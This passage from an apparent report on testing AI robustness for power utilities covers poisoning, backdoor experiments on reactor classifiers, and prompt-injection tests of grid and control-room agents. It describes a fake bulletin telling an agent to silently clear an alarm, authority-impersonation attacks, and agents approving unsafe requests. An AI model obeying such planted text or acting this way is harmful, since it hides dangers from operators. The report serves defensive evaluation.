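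With this noise, the earlier calculation would no longer reveal the newcomer's peak. The attacker multiplies each average by about 20, so a typical noise of 0.5 kW becomes an error of about 10 kW, more than twice the 4.1 kW they want to find. A forecast for a whole city could have this protection with little loss of accuracy, but the noise might make a forecast for a single street transformer useless. The utility should measure the clean error with and without the protection before choosing ε.

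It also needs to check whether a stated ε covers a customer or a single record. An ε of 0.01 per daily record sounds very strict, but for a customer with 365 records the guarantee may be as weak as ε = 3.65. Differential privacy does little to protect grid secrets such as a line's length, because many records reflect the same line and the model needs that information to work. It also does not stop someone from copying the model.

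### Poisoned training data

Testing for poisoning means attacking the training process. The tester works through these steps:

1. Train the model several times on clean data to see how much the results vary by chance.
2. Alter a known share of the training data, such as 1, 3 or 10 per cent, in a way the threat model allows.
3. Retrain with the same code and settings, including any checks that normally remove bad data.
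4. Compare the new models with the clean ones on data that nobody has altered.

Which records an attacker alters can matter more than how many. Suppose the example utility has 1,000 days of data and fits a separate formula to the 100 hottest. An attacker can lower the recorded peak by 100 MW on 30 days. If they choose the days at random, about three will be hot ones, and the forecast for hot days will fall by about 3 MW. If they spread all 30 across the hot days, the forecast will fall by about 30 MW, which is all the utility has to spare after its typical error.

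Both attacks alter 3 per cent of the data and lower its average demand by 3 MW, so checking the average would not distinguish them. A test that alters random records would miss most of the danger, so the tester should alter the records where changes would do the most damage, as a real attacker would.

The Idaho teams made less progress with poisoning than with copying. In 2022, Spirito and colleagues used a method that chooses which training labels to reverse, for example from "normal" to "fault". The first classifier they tested gave inconsistent results. It was only 72 per cent accurate before the attack, and the student who ran the experiment suspected a bug in her code, among other explanations. A second classifier, which labels each case according to the most similar known cases, became steadily less accurate as more labels were reversed.

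The 2023 team tried a subtler attack, which adds training records designed to make the model misclassify inputs the attacker has chosen. Spirito and colleagues generated the poisoned records but ran out of time before retraining a model on them. Neither project produced a figure utilities could use for how much poisoned data their models can tolerate.

Poisoning can also affect the results of the leakage tests. Wang and Luan cite research in which poisoning made membership inference much more effective, and other research in which a backdoor made a model harder to copy. A utility that finds altered records in its training data should therefore repeat the leakage tests as well as the accuracy tests.

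### Searching for a backdoor

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives its trigger. Someone could alter the example forecaster's software to subtract 100 MW from its forecast whenever yesterday's peak is exactly 987.6 MW and the forecast temperature is 31.3 °C. Ordinary accuracy tests would almost certainly miss this. A gradient search would probably miss it too, because the trigger doesn't affect the slope at nearby values.

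The example forecaster has so few inputs that a tester could try every combination. Temperatures from −10 °C to 40 °C and peaks from 500 MW to 1,500 MW, both in steps of 0.1, give about five million combinations, which a computer can check quickly. If the forecaster took 24 hourly temperatures instead, the temperatures alone would have more than 10^64 combinations.

For larger models, testers have to look for signs of a backdoor. They can search for a small change that pushes many different inputs towards the same answer, examine the model's internal numbers, or compare its answers with those of a trusted earlier version. If they find a trigger, they can prove it works by using it. If they find nothing, the model may still contain a kind of trigger they did not look for, so testing a finished model without its training data cannot rule out a backdoor.

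Testers can check a model more thoroughly if they have its training data, because they can look for altered records or train a replacement on data they have verified. Uploading the data would worsen the confidentiality problems of a shared testbed, so a company may prefer to do this work itself. Clean training data would not rule out tampering, since someone could have altered the original model after training.

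### Idaho's backdoor experiments

The Idaho reports call backdoors "Trojans". In 2022, Spirito and colleagues planted them in neural networks that classified data from a simulated reactor as steady or abnormal. The trigger was a pattern across 12 of the 97 measurements. To plant each Trojan, they retrained part of the network on only 200 samples, half of them with the trigger. At first the attack worked in about three-quarters of trials when the false answer was "abnormal" and half when it was "steady". After they corrected which part of the network they altered, it worked in all 18 further trials. Five or six measurements were enough for a reliable trigger.

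An attacker who made a dangerous event look steady could delay the operators' response. Spirito and colleagues reported in 2023 that planting a backdoor of this kind in a network left its accuracy on clean data at 99 per cent. When samples contained the backdoor's trigger, the share that the network classified as steady rose from 51 to 100 per cent.

The 2023 team then used another simulator, with 11 kinds of abnormal event, and tried to remove a backdoor by retraining the whole network on clean data that they had set aside. The false answer here was a failed feedwater pump:

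| | Before the backdoor | With the backdoor | After clean retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean data | 79.1% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Triggered samples classified as a pump failure | 3.6% | 98.4% | 6.4% |

Retraining almost removed the backdoor, but the team could confirm this only because they knew the trigger. A utility that retrained a purchased model would not know whether the model had contained a backdoor or whether retraining had removed it.

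In a second experiment, the false answer was "normal operation". The network gave that answer for 88.86 per cent of triggered samples both before the attack and after the retraining. The team found the exact match suspicious and planned to investigate. The trigger misled the network even without a backdoor, so this experiment is weaker evidence that the backdoor worked.

The team also looked for signs of tampering in the networks' final layers. Earlier research had suggested that the numbers linked to the attacker's chosen answer would stand out, but in Idaho they did so only occasionally. A classifier that used the average and range of those numbers identified tampered networks with 84 to 100 per cent accuracy, and the perfect scores surprised the team. The method might do much worse on models trained by others, because the team had trained all of these networks themselves and planted the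 backdoors in similar ways.

Their other defence screened the inputs. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then rebuilds it, on clean samples, so it would rebuild triggered ones badly. It caught every triggered sample in the test. With the fainter of two triggers, its accuracy was 95.64 per cent. Half the samples were clean and all the mistakes were false alarms, so it flagged about 8.7 per cent of the clean samples. If it checked one sample a minute, operators would get about 125 false alarms a day.

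Even that result was optimistic, because the team set the alarm threshold by eye after seeing the errors for both clean and triggered samples. A real defender would have to set it without having seen the trigger.

### Failed sensors and missing inputs

Inputs also go wrong without an attacker, when a sensor breaks, a clock is wrong or a data feed stops. To measure the effect, the tester simulates a fault in past data and compares the model's new output with the correct one. The change usually does not need to stay within a small perturbation bound, because a broken sensor can report any value.

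For the example forecaster, suppose the correct temperature is 30 °C and the forecast is already going to be 20 MW too low. If the weather feed fails, the result depends on what the software uses instead:

| Temperature the model receives | Forecast | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 30 °C, the correct value | 1,000 MW | 20 MW |
| 29 °C, the last value received | 988 MW | 32 MW |
| 26 °C, the average for the month | 952 MW | 68 MW |
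| 24 °C, from a feed that stuck days ago | 928 MW | 92 MW |
| 0 °C, because the software fills gaps with zeros | 640 MW | 380 MW |

The utility's 50 MW reserve covers only the first two cases. The zero causes the largest error, but staff would probably notice a forecast of 640 MW in a heatwave. The monthly average is more dangerous because 952 MW looks plausible and still leaves the utility short.

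The test should make inputs that share a cable or a supplier fail together. If the software replaces yesterday's peak of 960 MW with an older figure of 920 MW, the shortfall is 42 MW, which the reserve can cover. The reserve can also cover the 32 MW shortfall when the software uses the last temperature received. But if both happen at once, the shortfall is 54 MW and the forecaster fails.

The gap-filling rule often sits in separate software, so testing only the uploaded model may miss it. Xu and Teng included gap-filling in their tests with blocked inputs. A utility that uses Mjölnir should ask whether it can upload the gap-filling software with the model.

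Some failures stop the whole system before the model receives a bad value. In 2022, Spirito and colleagues sent a flood of network traffic to a reactor simulator and a connected industrial controller. The controller detected the flood and displayed a warning, but communication stopped and the simulator crashed, making data difficult to collect. A utility can test for this kind of failure only on a copy of the full system, including the network that carries the model's inputs.

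## Testing language models and AI agents

CESER and LLNL built Stormbreaker, their July 2026 extension of Mjölnir, to test language models and AI agents. Testers have far more to vary with these systems than with a demand forecaster, which takes the same few inputs every day and returns a number. A language model accepts any text, and an AI agent can act on what it reads.

The Department of Energy argues that the usual way of testing language models leaves too much out. Testers put a fixed set of questions to several models and compare the scores, so the only thing that changes is the model. An agent's behaviour also depends on:

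- its standing instructions, which set out its role and limits;
- the prompt, meaning the user's request;
- its skills, which are written guidance for particular kinds of task;
- its tools, such as a grid simulator or a program that searches maintenance records;
- its environment, including the data and equipment it can reach.

DOE considers fixed tests useful for comparing models but warns that a good score may not carry over to a changing workplace. A utility that picks the top-scoring model, writes its own instructions for it and connects it to the utility's outage database has built an agent that nobody has tested.

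DOE has described two Stormbreaker methods, configuration transfer and limit discovery, but has not said which models, tools or environments Stormbreaker offers. Researchers have published experiments that resemble both methods.

### Configuration transfer

In configuration transfer, the tester varies one or more components, holds the rest fixed and measures the effect. Suppose a utility wants an agent that reads a substation's alarm log and names the faulty device. It can choose from 3 language models, 4 sets of instructions and 2 sets of tools, which gives 24 configurations. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same configuration can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The utility therefore runs each configuration 20 times, for a total of 480 runs.

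These are the results for two of the models with the same instructions:

| | General tools only | With a log-reading tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Model B | 9 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Model B with the log-reading tool is the best choice. A test with only general tools would have favoured model A, and averaging over both sets of tools would have hidden the difference, because A succeeds in 29 of 40 runs overall and B in 28.

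The utility could instead start from one configuration and change one component at a time. That takes only 7 configurations and 140 runs, but it can miss the best combination. Suppose the utility starts with model A and general tools, which score 16. Switching to model B lowers the score to 9, and adding the log-reading tool to model A instead lowers it to 13. The utility would then reject both changes and never test model B with the log-reading tool.

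Even all 480 runs cover only the configurations on the list. Testing in three environments would take 1,440 runs, and the utility would have to repeat them whenever a supplier updated a model. Refining all four sets of instructions while working with model A would also put the other models at a disadvantage in the comparison.

### Better tools in a digital substation

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, although it does not use DOE's term. It tested agents on digital substations, where protective devices exchange data over a network under the IEC 61850 standard. In 30 of the 81 tasks, the agent reads configuration files, for example to find an unauthorised change, and in another 30 it analyses recorded network traffic. The other 21 are live tasks, in which the agent interacts with a simulated device and may have to open a circuit breaker or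 change a protection setting.

When a task involves changing the device, the scoring software can check the device's state, so an agent cannot earn those points just by claiming success. The team tested three OpenAI models and two open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Some agents had only general tools, mainly a command line, while others also had CritLayer, a set of functions for communicating with substation equipment.

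| Model | Live tasks, general tools | Live tasks, CritLayer | All tasks, general tools | All tasks, CritLayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% | 82.5% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% | 69.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% | 36.3% | 56.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% | 67.9% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 25.5% | 82.4% | 69.8% | 89.4% |

The tools changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. On live tasks, GPT-5 nano beat both open-weight models when all three had general tools but came last when they had CritLayer. With the extra tools, Qwen3.5's score on recorded traffic fell from 90.0 to 86.7 per cent, a drop equal to one task in thirty.

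Keppler and colleagues write that current models struggle to manipulate live systems "without specialized tools". The qualification matters because GPT-5.1 completed nearly all the live tasks once it had those tools. The headline scores range from 43.3 per cent for GPT-5 nano to 86.4 per cent for GPT-5.1, but they fall between the results for the two sets of tools and so describe neither. The results with specialized tools are more relevant to an operator worried about attackers, since a capable attacker can write tools too.

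CritBench's simulated devices use real communication protocols but not the proprietary software in manufacturers' relays, so an agent that opens a breaker in the simulation might fail on a particular company's equipment.

### Limit discovery

In limit discovery, the tester makes a scenario progressively harder until the model fails. For the alarm-log agent, the results might be:

| Level | Scenario | Successes |
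|---|---|---|
| 1 | One fault and 5 alarms | 20 of 20 |
| 2 | One fault and 50 alarms | 19 of 20 |
| 3 | As level 2, but one device's clock is wrong | 13 of 20 |
| 4 | As level 3, but with two faults at once | 4 of 20 |

The agent can handle a long list of alarms but has trouble when events appear in the wrong order. It would have had a perfect score on a fixed test at level 1. Over all levels, it succeeded in 56 of 80 runs, or 70 per cent. An agent that succeeded 14 times at every level would have the same total, but the tested agent is more useful, provided that staff can recognise the hard cases and keep them away from it.

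The tester has to define failure before starting. If the utility requires 18 successes out of 20, the agent reaches its limit between levels 2 and 3, but if half is enough, the limit is between levels 3 and 4. The difference between 20 and 19 successes is too small to mean anything with so few runs.

How the agent fails also matters. If it reports in the 16 failures at level 4 that it cannot identify the fault, an engineer takes over and loses a few minutes. If it instead confidently names the wrong device, a repair crew may drive to the wrong substation. The success count is 4 in both cases, so the tester should record the two kinds of failure separately.

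Limit discovery tests only the difficulties that the tester chooses to add. In this example, those are more alarms, a wrong clock and a second fault, so the test would not reveal that the agent misreads dates in a particular format. Each step should change only one thing. If level 3 had introduced the wrong clock and the extra alarms together, the tester could not tell which of them caused the failures.

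When a model passes level 4, a tester can write level 5. This gives the method a clear advantage over fixed tests, which stop being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that this is happening with tests of hacking ability. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said the company's agents had surpassed every public benchmark of that kind within four weeks.

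Running all four levels on all 24 configurations would take 1,920 runs. It is more practical to use configuration transfer first, pick the best two or three configurations, and then look for their limits.

### Agents doing engineers' work

Some public tests measure whether agents can do a power engineer's job when nobody is attacking them. Two related benchmarks under the name PowerAgentBench, from teams that share members, gave quite different results.

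*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) covers how a grid behaves in the seconds after a disturbance. In the first task, a computer model of a solar plant failed all eight quality tests because its controls reacted too strongly. Agents had five attempts to repair it and could change only four settings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten of their runs, usually at the first attempt, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine.

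For the second task, agents received ten possible short circuits and a store of past simulations. They had to pick the three most dangerous, simulate them and evaluate remedies. GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in all ten runs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine each, and Haiku 4.5 in seven. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a much smaller model, never succeeded. Haiku and Qwen failed mostly because they had trouble operating the simulator, not because they misjudged the danger.

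These scores are impressive, but the prompt set out the work in seven steps, from reading the list of faults to comparing the remedies. The task therefore measured an agent's ability to follow an engineer's procedure far more than its ability to devise one, though following a procedure is also useful.

Agents had to plan their own search in Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*. The test grid had 46 lines and transformers, which makes 1,035 possible pairs that could fail together. An agent could check 80 pairs and then had to report the 20 that would cause the worst overloads. The team repeated this on eight versions of the grid, and compared the agents with simple scripts:

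| Method | Average share of the 20 worst pairs reported, with evidence |
|---|---|
| Script that checks the most heavily loaded pairs first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Script that picks pairs at random | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

GPT-5.5 scored well above chance but well below the simple script. The agent had the script's ranking as one of its tools, so GPT-5.5 could have matched the script's score by calling that tool and checking the first 80 pairs. Adding a line of advice to the instructions might close the gap, and configuration transfer is the way to test this.

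Command-R failed because it submitted a report for only one of the eight grids. It found 13 per cent of the worst pairs on average but got credit for only 2 per cent. Mylonas and colleagues used a simplified calculation that ignores voltage, and they do not treat the results as a ranking of models.

In *PowerBench* (2026), a separate benchmark, several leading models did reasonably well on tasks about a single device but struggled to analyse several devices together. Many failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed. A utility that tests an agent on one transformer at a time should also test it on five together before trusting it with a whole substation.

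### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts text where a language model will read it, and the model follows it as an instruction. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the model, from indirect injection, in which the text sits in a document, email, web page or tool result that the model reads. The attack works because the model receives its real instructions and everything else as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

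Suppose a control-room agent summarises equipment bulletins and can also clear alarms. An attacker sends a fake bulletin saying that a transformer's temperature alarm is faulty and that AI assistants should clear it without telling the operator. An engineer would find that instruction odd and phone the manufacturer. If the agent obeys it, the operator won't learn that the transformer is overheating.

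The attacker only has to get text in front of the agent and does not need access to the control system. Control rooms receive a lot of outside text, including suppliers' notices, work orders and messages from neighbouring grid operators. If the agent has no tools and only writes summaries, a false sentence in that text can still mislead a person, who has a chance to notice it. If the agent has tools, an injection can influence which one it uses and what values it enters.

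Attackers can also hide instructions in skill files, a form of prompt injection studied in *Skill-Inject* (2026). This is hard to defend against because the agent is supposed to follow skill files. OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks prompt injection first among the threats to applications built on language models.

To measure the risk, a tester can run the agent 20 times with an ordinary bulletin and 20 times with the same bulletin plus the planted sentence. If the agent clears the alarm once in the first set and 9 times in the second, the sentence has raised the rate from 5 to 45 per cent. Without the first set, the tester would blame the attack for mistakes that the agent makes anyway. The tester should also check that the agent still summarises the bulletin, since an agent that refused to read any documents would resist every injection but be useless.

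Text has no obvious equivalent of a perturbation bound in degrees or megawatts, so the threat model can instead specify which documents the attacker can write, how many messages they can send, and whether they see the agent's replies.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, lists prompt injection among the risks of using AI in OT. It also advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, mainly because they are unreliable and can invent facts. The agencies recommend sending data out of the OT network to the AI system rather than giving the system lasting access to the network. After a prompt injection, an agent set up this way could still write a false summary but could not open a breaker.

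CISA adds that companies typically use language models in their business networks, so agents that clear alarms are not yet common.

### Attacks on a simulated control room

The most detailed public test of such attacks in the energy sector uses a simulated nuclear plant. In *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), five agents using the same language model acted as a control-room team, including a senior operator with final authority and a safety adviser. An attacker could send the team messages while posing as a manager, a maintenance worker, an equipment supplier or an outsider such as a regulator, or could send them through another AI agent that the team might consult.

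The attacker could send up to ten messages in a session and saw a short summary of the effects after each one. The simulator tracked six safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor core, and an attack succeeded if the plant lost any of them. Judging attacks this way is better than asking another language model whether the agents' replies sound dangerous, because the result depends on what happened to the plant.

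In the first experiment, an attack agent wrote new messages for each session, and the team ran 574 valid sessions against each of two models. In the second, they replayed 149 recorded sequences of messages to four models:

| Model | Successful attacks, new messages | Successful attacks, replayed messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | not tested | 12.1% |
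| Qwen3.5 35B | not tested | 11.4% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the weaker of the two models tested against new messages but the strongest of the four tested against replayed ones. The attack agent could change its approach after each reply, which a recording cannot do. The recordings were also a filtered selection, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference. Replaying messages is the fairer way to compare models, but injection scores for new messages are a better guide to what a live attacker could do.

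Posing as someone in authority was the most effective strategy in the first experiment, with success rates of 37.8 per cent against GPT-5.4 mini and 54.2 per cent against Claude Haiku 4.5. Gradually building up to a dangerous request came second. Attempts to make the agents reveal hidden instructions rarely led to the loss of a safety function.

Of the 149 recordings, 50 defeated at least one model and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have largely different weaknesses, and suggest that a panel of different models could be safer if each could veto an action. They describe the panel's perfect score on these recordings as an upper bound. The overlap is close to what chance would produce. If the four models failed independently at the rates in the table, about 55 recordings would be expected to defeat at least one model, and about 0.02 to defeat all four. The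 results therefore do not show that one model is strong where another is weak. A panel would also veto some correct actions, which could be dangerous in an emergency.

The team also tested ten guardrails, which are software checks such as requiring two agents to agree on an important action. In one set of conditions, with the plant running normally and the safety adviser active, the full set of guardrails cut successful attacks on GPT-5.4 mini from 18.1 to 1.4 per cent. With the same guardrails, successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 33.3 to 43.1 per cent. That increase is seven sessions out of 72 and could be chance, but the guardrails clearly did not give Haiku the same protection.

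Lee and colleagues suggest that the guardrails respond to requests in a recognisable format, while Haiku more often wrote its harmful replies as ordinary prose. The safety adviser was also a language model, and the Haiku version approved many false requests that the GPT version vetoed. A supplier's claim that its guardrails stop a given share of attacks is therefore incomplete unless the supplier also names the language model used.

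The simulator is a simplified plant described in text, so these percentages do not estimate the danger at a real reactor. The agents had authority over the plant, and a rule-based program took the place of a human approver for the more important actions.

### How old the models are

Most of these results are for models that developers had surpassed by December 2026. CritBench's strongest model was GPT-5.1. Of the four models that Lee and colleagues call "frontier", GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were the small, cheap versions in their families, and the other two were modest open-weight models. PowerAgentBench tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, which were closer to the best available in mid-2026, but newer models have since surpassed them too.

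The ability scores are therefore best read as minimums. A current model would probably do better on the live substation tasks with general tools, and perhaps on the search for dangerous pairs of outages. Resistance to injection is harder to predict, because a more capable model may spot suspicious messages more often but may also be given more tools and authority. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested the newer Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 on a simulated local grid. The models usually checked doubtful data without being asked, but a planted note led some to approve unsafe requests.

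### Attack skills in defenders' hands

Stormbreaker users can test an AI system's offensive and defensive skills, often with the same test. An agent that can work out how to open a breaker in a simulated substation could help a utility find the weakness or help an intruder exploit it. A high score is therefore desirable in a defensive tool but worrying if anyone can download the model.

One example of the defensive use is ALOHA, a system that researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), another DOE laboratory, built on Anthropic's Claude to reconstruct cyberattacks. After an attack, other companies usually get only a written account, and specialists may need weeks to rebuild the steps. A defender gives ALOHA the account, and ALOHA rebuilds the attack and runs it against an isolated copy of the target. The defender then strengthens the protections and runs the attack again.

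PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) describes a trial on a simulated water treatment plant, where dealing with an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours. The laboratory says this would normally take weeks, but it does not describe a team doing the same job by hand. It also does not give a success rate over repeated runs or the version of Claude used. The trial shows that the method can work, but a utility could not use it to predict how often ALOHA would succeed on its own systems.

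In one run, a tool the researchers had prepared failed, and Claude reached the goal by another known method, according to SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*. Such persistence helps defenders test thoroughly. But testers cannot assume an agent will stop when one approach fails, so they have to isolate the test environment from real equipment.

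Results are difficult to publish because they can help attackers as well as defenders. Configuration transfer shows which tool or instruction turns failure into success, and limit discovery can show how much confusion will stop a utility's monitoring agent from noticing an intruder. But if a laboratory publishes nothing, outsiders cannot check its claims and other utilities cannot learn from its results.

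Researchers differ in how much of their work they release. Keppler and colleagues published their code. Lee and colleagues are releasing the simulator and the attack messages but not the inner workings of the agent that wrote them. Loc Truong, who leads the ALOHA project at PNNL, would like to make it open source if possible, but his colleague Kristopher Willis told SIGNAL Media he was "reluctant to say" that would happen. The laboratory would first have to approve the release, which includes proving that the software is safe to make public.

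Messages that fool agents in a fictional plant seem reasonable to publish, because they contain little that would help someone attack a particular company. But working steps for attacking a product in use should go to the manufacturer and its customers first. In either case, a laboratory can safely publish the model's version, the kinds of tools it had, the number of runs, the definition of success and the overall score.

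There is also a scientific reason to keep some scenarios private. Developers may train on public answers, deliberately or by accident, and the score would then measure memorization. Mylonas and colleagues allow for a sealed version of their benchmark, with the answers on a separate server that the agent cannot reach. DOE has not said whether Stormbreaker's scenarios will be public or what its users may publish about their results.

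## Comparing models and reading the scores

The Department of Energy promises "apples-to-apples comparisons" that show which model is most robust "and by what margin". Those comparisons require testing every model with the same data, threat model, perturbation bound, search effort and definition of failure.

### What has to match

Different test data can reverse a ranking. Shi and colleagues found that attacks on regional and national demand data changed the forecasts of TimesFM, a pre-trained forecaster, less than those of another model, TimeLLM. On data from individual customers, the same kinds of attack changed TimesFM's forecasts at least 140 times as much as TimeLLM's, measured by squared error. A utility should therefore compare models on its own data or on very similar data.

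To compare models, testers must give the attacker the same goal and the same access to each one. Matching the perturbation bound is harder when each model has its own alarm. Anand and Pappas trained two versions of an electricity forecaster, each against attacks that stay just below the threshold of a different alarm. One alarm checks whether the incoming data follow a normal pattern, and the other compares them with earlier forecasts. Under attack, the version with the pattern alarm was off by 225 kilowatts on average, and the version with the forecast alarm by 108. But the pattern alarm let through attacks 2.7 times as large. Anand and Pappas judge the version with the pattern alarm more robust because its error was smaller relative to the size of the attack.

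That is a reasonable way to compare the models alone, if error grows roughly in proportion to the attack. A utility that buys a model and its alarm together should prefer the forecast alarm, because an attacker who avoids detection could do only half as much damage. The forecast alarm also went off falsely two or three times a year, compared with four or five times a month for the pattern alarm.

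A model that faced a weaker search gets a better score. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that more searching can only make a model look weaker. If a quick search already puts a new model below a thoroughly tested one at every bound, the tester can therefore reject the new model without searching further. In their example, the quick search used a third of the full number of queries.

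Which model ranks higher can also depend on how failure is defined. The example forecaster's error more than doubles, from 20 MW to 44 MW, when an attacker lowers the temperature by 2 °C. Suppose a second forecaster's error grows by only a fifth under attack, from 40 MW to 48 MW. A score based on error growth would favour the second forecaster, even though its error under attack is larger and would leave the utility with only 2 MW of its 50 MW reserve.

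### Two forecasters over 200 days

Suppose the utility compares the example forecaster, model A, with a neural network, model B. A's clean error is 20 MW and B's is 15 MW. The utility tests both models on the same 200 past days against an attacker who can change the forecast temperature by up to 2 °C. A model fails on a day if its forecast is more than 50 MW too low.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
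|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 166 days | 22 days | 188 days |
| A fails | 4 days | 8 days | 12 days |
| Total | 170 days | 30 days | 200 days |

A fails on 6 per cent of days and B on 15 per cent, a gap of 9 percentage points. The 8 days on which both fail cannot show which model is better, so the gap depends only on the 26 days on which they differ:

Gap = (22 − 4) / 200 = 0.09

Standard error = √(22 + 4 − (22 − 4)² / 200) / 200 = √24.38 / 200 ≈ 0.025

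95% interval = 0.09 ± 1.96 × 0.0247 ≈ 0.04 to 0.14

The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from one set of 200 days to another. Model A is very probably more robust, but its true advantage could be anywhere from 4 to 14 points. DOE has not said whether Mjölnir's margins come with such a range.

Using the same days for both models makes the estimate more precise. If each vendor had tested on a separate set of 200 days, the same failure rates would give an interval of about 3 to 15 points, and one vendor's days might have had easier weather.

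The calculation assumes that days are independent, which is optimistic because hot days come in spells. If days always came in pairs with identical results, the test would contain only 100 independent results and the interval would widen to about 2 to 16 points. A tester can allow for this by treating each week or heatwave as one unit.

### The more accurate or the more robust model

B is more accurate partly because its forecast responds more strongly to temperature. On the hottest days, each degree changes B's forecast by 20 MW and A's by 12 MW. A false reduction of 2 °C therefore lowers B's forecast by 40 MW, which leaves only 10 MW of the reserve to cover ordinary error. The same attack lowers A's forecast by 24 MW and leaves 26 MW.

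Choosing A adds 5 MW of error every day but results in 9 fewer failures per 100 attacked days. Suppose each megawatt of error costs $500 a day and each failure costs $5 million. A's extra error then costs $2,500 a day, while its robustness saves an average of $450,000 on each attacked day. A is worth choosing if attackers strike on more than about one day in 180, or twice a year. Across the interval, the break-even point ranges from one day in 84 to one day in 276.

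A real attacker who has broken into the weather feed can wait for a day when the attack will work instead of striking on a random day. If failures are independent from day to day, an intruder with ten days of access has a 46 per cent chance of finding a day on which A fails and an 80 per cent chance of finding one on which B fails. With fifty days, the chances rise to 95 per cent for A and nearly 100 per cent for B. A's advantage therefore matters most to a utility that catches intruders quickly.

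A utility that can afford both models could plan for the higher of the two forecasts. An attacker who lowered the temperature for both would then succeed on only 8 of the 200 days, though the utility would buy more power than it needs on many other days.

*QSTAformer* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a model that assesses whether a grid's voltage will remain stable. Training the model against attacks made it much more robust but reduced its accuracy by up to 5 per cent.

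In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the accuracy of 21 forecasting models with their robustness to simulated faults rather than attacks. They ranked the models by error on clean data and again by how much the faults increased that error. The correlation between the rankings was −0.54, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. One model, iTransformer, ranked third for accuracy but last for robustness.

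That negative correlation depends on measuring robustness by the percentage growth in error, which favours models that were already inaccurate. The "naive" forecaster, which repeats the latest value, came last for accuracy but fourth for robustness, even though its mean squared error under faults was 56 per cent higher than iTransformer's. Ranking the same models by mean squared error under faults gives a correlation with clean accuracy of only about 0.05. By that measure, accurate models are no more fragile than the others, but a buyer still cannot use clean accuracy to predict which models will have low error under faults.

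The ranking also depended on the kind of fault. It barely changed when Zhao and colleagues distorted the data briefly, but it broke down when data went missing during a change in the system's behaviour or when one sensor's fault spread to others.

### No failures in 60 runs

An AI agent that sometimes fails can still get a perfect score in a short test. Suppose an agent resists a planted instruction in all 60 runs. If its true failure rate were 5 per cent, the chance of that result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. The test therefore rules out failure rates much above 5 per cent, but few lower ones. An agent that fails 2 per cent of the time would get a perfect score in 30 per cent of such tests.

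If a model has no failures in testing, the upper limit on its true failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. After 20 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent (the approximation gives 15). Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without a failure.

Small differences between agents are just as uncertain. If one agent fails in none of 60 runs and another fails in two of 60, the second may be no worse. If two equally good agents had two failures between them, one agent would have both about half the time.

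The best of many scores also tends to overstate the true success rate. If a utility tests 24 configurations of an agent 20 times each, and every configuration has a true success rate of 80 per cent, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one will score 19 or 20 out of 20. The utility should run the winner again and use only the new runs to estimate its success rate.

These limits apply only to runs like those in the test. Sixty runs with the same planted sentence give little evidence of how the agent would respond to a sentence that an attacker has rewritten after watching it refuse.

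### Defences that fell to tailored attacks

A comparison of two models can be unfair even when both face the same search with the same settings. Suppose a vendor adds a step to model A that rounds the temperature to the nearest whole degree. A tiny change in temperature then usually has no effect on the forecast, so the slope is zero and a gradient search has no direction to follow. The tester records no shift, even though an attacker who enters 28 °C instead of 30 °C still lowers the forecast by 24 MW.

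This problem misled researchers for years. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven made the gradient useless by including a step with no slope, adding randomness or running the calculation through so many stages that the slope vanished or exploded. The researchers designed attacks to get around each obstacle. They kept steps like the rounding when calculating the model's output but ignored them when calculating the slope. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly, within the perturbation bounds the defenders had set.

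Adversarial training held up better. One model trained this way still classified 47 per cent of attacked images correctly. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training remains the main defence to have withstood repeated attacks, but it requires a lot of computation for large models and doesn't protect against kinds of attack that were absent from the training.

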